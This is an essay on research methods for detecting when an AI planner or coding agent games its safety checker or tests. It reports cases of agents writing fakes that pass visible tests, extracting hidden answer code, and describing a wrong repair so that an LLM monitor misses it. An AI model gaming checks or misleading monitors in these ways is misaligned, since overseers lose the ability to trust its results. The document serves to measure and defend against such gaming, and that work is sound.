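A held-out checker is less useful for detecting gaming when it resembles the loop's checker. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, made hidden tests by randomly setting aside up to 30% of the existing tests for each programming problem. The hidden tests added little to what a language-model judge could already detect. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, three commercial agents wrote nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged four of the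 nine to be honest attempts. Three other programs used shortcuts that didn't solve the problem in general, but passed every test because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Randomly splitting one set of kitchen rules into visible and hidden checks would have the same weakness.

Researchers can also make the auditing checker stricter than the training checker. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a lenient evaluator for the training reward and a strict one only for auditing, and reports both pass rates.

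### When one checker finds 2% unsafe and the other finds 15%

Suppose the loop's checker finds hazards in 20% of the first drafts and 2% of the plans after five rounds of feedback. A paper could report that revision removed 90% of the unsafe plans. But if the held-out checker finds hazards in 20% of the first drafts and 15% of the final plans, the independently measured fall is 5 percentage points, compared with the reported 18.

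At the start, the loop's checker and the held-out checker found hazards in the same percentage of plans. In the latest plans, the held-out checker's percentage is 13 points higher. Equal percentages at the start don't mean that the checkers flagged the same plans, so the researchers need to compare the results task by task. These invented counts fit the percentages.

| Out of 300 tasks | First drafts | After five rounds |
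|---|---|---|
| Both checkers find a hazard | 48 | 5 |
| Only the loop's checker does | 12 | 1 |
| Only the held-out checker does | 12 | 40 |
| Neither does | 228 | 254 |

The number of hazards that only the held-out checker can detect has more than tripled. To work out how this affects the people in the house, we can assume that the held-out checker is right and that every plan would complete its task if it ran.

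| Out of 300 tasks | Completed safely | Completed unsafely | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 240 | 60 | 0 |
| Gate alone | 228 | 12 | 60 |
| Five rounds of feedback, then the gate | 254 | 40 | 6 |

The loop is a real safety gain over a single draft, with unsafe runs falling from 60 to 40 and safe completions rising. But compared with the gate alone, it adds 26 safe completions and 28 unsafe ones. Someone who saw only the loop's figures would not know that the gate alone causes fewer accidents.

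The redraw arm helps explain the 13-point gap. If redrawing without feedback also ends at 2% and 15%, repeated attempts were enough to get unsafe plans past an imperfect checker. If redrawing ends at 4% and 8%, the gap is only 4 points, and the feedback must account for most of the other 9. Comparing the two feedback arms would show whether the task errors or the hazard reports were responsible.

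Plotting the gap between visible and hidden test scores after every round shows whether more revision closes it. Zhao and colleagues did this for their coding agents and found that the gap didn't disappear with more search. In several settings, the largest gaps grew. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake that looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. The fake passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the fake because it compared only the visible scores.

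*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without any reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. A planner might likewise learn to close the fridge and to keep knives away from people, then put a knife down beside a child to close the fridge. This failure is as dangerous to the child as deliberate gaming, but it needs a different repair.

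### Hazards missing from the loop's checker

The next part of the experiment tests whether a planner becomes more careful in general or only learns the checker's rules. Before the runs begin, the researchers remove a random fifth of the hazard rules from the loop's checker but keep them in the held-out checker. The written standard in the prompt still covers those hazards. Because the choice is random, the removed rules shouldn't be systematically harder to follow than the others.

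If violations of the rules removed from the checker's feedback fall as much as violations of the other rules, the planner has learned something that extends beyond that feedback. If violations of the removed rules stay level, the loop has corrected only what it measures. If they rise, the repairs may be creating hazards that the checker doesn't test for. For example, a planner that learns to keep bleach away from food might move it from the counter to the floor, where a toddler can reach it.

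Removing rules at random is a poor model of hazards that nobody thought of, so the researchers could ask people from outside the project, such as nurses or parents of small children, to add hazards to some of the scenes. *Who Tests the Testers?* takes a more systematic approach, estimating how much of the possible unsafe behaviour a benchmark's rules leave uncovered. The estimate could depend on the order in which the rules are applied, so the paper reports the spread across five random orders.

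### Tasks with no safe solution

Suppose the robot has to heat soup in the microwave, and the only container is a metal pot. No plan can do this safely. If the loop reports a success, either the checker made a mistake or the planner gamed it. The planner should refuse, ask for a suitable bowl, or stop when it runs out of attempts.

Each impossible task needs a matching possible version, in this case the same kitchen with a glass bowl on the shelf. A planner that refuses both may be cautious, but it isn't responding to the bowl. The redraw arm also helps, because it shows how often an unsafe plan gets accepted by luck.

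The researchers must also confirm that the task is impossible. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues ran their altered software tests on the original correct repair and on an empty one, both of which should fail if the task is impossible. They discarded 8.8% of the tasks with one altered result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests because one of the two repairs passed. For a household task, the researchers could run the twin's safe solution without the glass bowl, along with a plan that does nothing. In a small formal model of the kitchen, a conventional planning program could search all the plans up to a given length.

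Pass rates leave out what the planner does before it stops. *The Troy Moment* (2026) studies how agents act on impossible tasks from seven software projects, where they can't pass the tests without changing something they were told to protect. The household experiment should also record what the planner does when it can't complete a task. A planner that reports the missing bowl in round one is more useful than one that submits ten dangerous plans and fails only because the checker catches them all.

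### Blind audits and a second simulator

Both checkers are programs, so people should also examine a random sample of the accepted plans, perhaps 60 from each arm. The reviewers should see the task, the actions and a video of the simulation, but not the arm, the round or either checker's verdict.

In their audit of LPS-BENCH, Chen and colleagues used two annotators who worked independently and couldn't see the automatic evaluator's verdicts. The researchers sampled 72 runs from each of three models, covering all nine types of risk, without regard to those verdicts. An audit of only the plans that a checker rejects can find false alarms but not missed hazards. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the programs that their automatic methods flagged and spot-checked some of the rest, so their count of reward hacking is a lower bound.

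Auditors shouldn't see the planner's own explanations. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in the transcripts of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. In one case, the monitor missed a wrong repair because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility". A planner's explanations might mislead people in the same way.

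Once the auditors have decided whether a plan is unsafe, they can use the full record to classify the cause. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) sets conditions for such labels in advance. Some kinds of violation count only if the attempt affected the verifier or the reward. A clearly intended attempt that had no effect gets a separate label, and so does a suspicious run with too little evidence.

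The audit also gives the held-out checker's error rates, which the researchers can use to correct its figures. If it wrongly flags a share *u* of safe plans and misses a share *m* of unsafe ones, the corrected unsafe share is

(H − *u*) / (1 − *u* − *m*)

with H written as a fraction. If *u* is 3% and *m* is 20%, the fall from 20% to 15% becomes a fall from about 22% to 16%. To estimate *u* and *m*, the auditors need to see some rejected plans too, and the correction assumes that the error rates stay the same from the first round to the last.

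Rerunning plans in a second simulator tests for a different problem, which is whether they exploit errors in the first simulator's physics. Zhong and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary search for ways to land simulated aircraft found a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, giving the landing a perfect score. Rerunning a random subset of accepted household plans with different physics software should expose many such errors.

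A smaller subset can run on a real robot with harmless substitutes, such as a blunt knife and coloured water instead of bleach. This also tests things that both simulators may get wrong, such as how firmly the robot grips a wet glass.

### Deciding in advance how to score gaming

METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

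| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The same runs therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The first two also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. If METR had chosen its rule after seeing the results, it could have justified a wide range of conclusions.

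Discarding the doubtful runs can bias the results because it removes some tasks more than others. In METR's case, it left no data for several long tasks that would have been informative. In the invented kitchen example, the loop released 294 plans and the held-out checker found hazards in 40. If the researchers discarded those 40 as "gamed", all the remaining plans would count as safe. Counting the 40 as unsafe gives a safety rate of 86%.

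The researchers should therefore write down their rules before the first run. The simplest rule is that an accepted plan with a confirmed hazard counts as unsafe, whatever the planner's goal was. They also need a rule for crashes and other technical failures. Chen and colleagues excluded such runs from their safety rates unless the agent had already done something unsafe, so a late crash could not remove an earlier violation from the count. The researchers should also set the main comparison, the maximum number of rounds and the severity weights in advance.

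### How much do clean runs prove?

A loop with no unsafe plans in its test may still produce some in use. If the true chance of an unsafe plan is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 25 clean runs, the exact upper bound on the rate of unsafe plans is about 11%, so the test can't rule out one unsafe plan in nine. With 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives about 3,000 as the number needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%, but the largest of the eight safety test sets it reviews had only 2,100 prompts.

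Even a 1% rate of unsafe plans can be a lot for a household robot. If the robot does ten chores a day, the chance of at least one unsafe plan in a month is about 95%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes the same point about software agents and adds that if a person approves every action during the test, the result bounds the failure rate only with that person present.

The formula also assumes independent runs. Five tasks with five runs each make 25 runs, but if each task always turns out the same way, they provide only five independent observations and the bound is 45%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that trials on real robots may also be linked by a shared setup or operator. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits how AI developers report results at or near zero. One developer counts repeated attempts at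 a single task, while another counts tasks with 30 attempts each. Neither count can be used directly as *n* in the formula, and a 0% with no denominator can't be interpreted.

### Comparing the same tasks and weighing the harm

Comparing two arms on the same tasks makes it easier to detect a difference, because a task that is dangerous in one arm is often dangerous in the other. The test uses only the tasks whose result changed. In the worked example, the held-out checker finds 60 unsafe plans before revision and 45 after it. Suppose 20 tasks went from unsafe to safe and 5 went the other way. If revision had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

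Now suppose 35 tasks became safe and 20 became unsafe. The net fall is still 15, but chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. Treating the two sets of plans as independent samples would give about 11% in both cases. If each task has several runs, the researchers should compare per-task averages so that repeated runs don't count as extra tasks.

Adding runs until a difference becomes significant produces false positives. *Physical AI* describes a test for robot policies that controls the error rate even when trials stop early, and it can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%.

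Weighting hazards by severity can reverse the result. Suppose 50 of the 60 original hazards are minor, with a weight of 1, and 10 are severe, with a weight of 10. If there are 30 minor and 15 severe hazards after revision, the number of hazards has fallen by a quarter, but the weighted total has risen from 150 to 180.

The weights are a value judgement, so the paper should also report the number of hazards at each level. Farag and colleagues had two language models rate the severity of each hazard from 1 to 10, averaged the ratings, and sorted the hazards into four levels. Three human judges then compared 30 pairs of hazards from different levels, and the majority agreed with the ranking in 28. That agreement supports the order of the levels, but not the claim that one severe hazard is as bad as ten minor ones.

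### Where a held-out checker stops helping

If both checkers miss the same hazard, such as the boiling water in the mug, the gap will be zero. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because their hidden tests are also finite. The human audit reduces this risk only if the auditors have information the checkers lacked, so they may need the original photographs of the room as well as the simulator's version.

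A held-out checker also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. If they try 20 prompts and keep the one with the best held-out score, they have selected for that checker's mistakes, even though the planner never saw its feedback.

Developers will reasonably want to add the hazards a held-out checker finds to the loop's own checker. Zhao and colleagues tried something similar by giving their agents visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Adding the missing rules may therefore help on some household tasks but not others. Measuring the result would require new rules that played no part in the changes. Developers could keep a second held-out checker sealed until the system is finished, use it once, and publish the score whatever it is.
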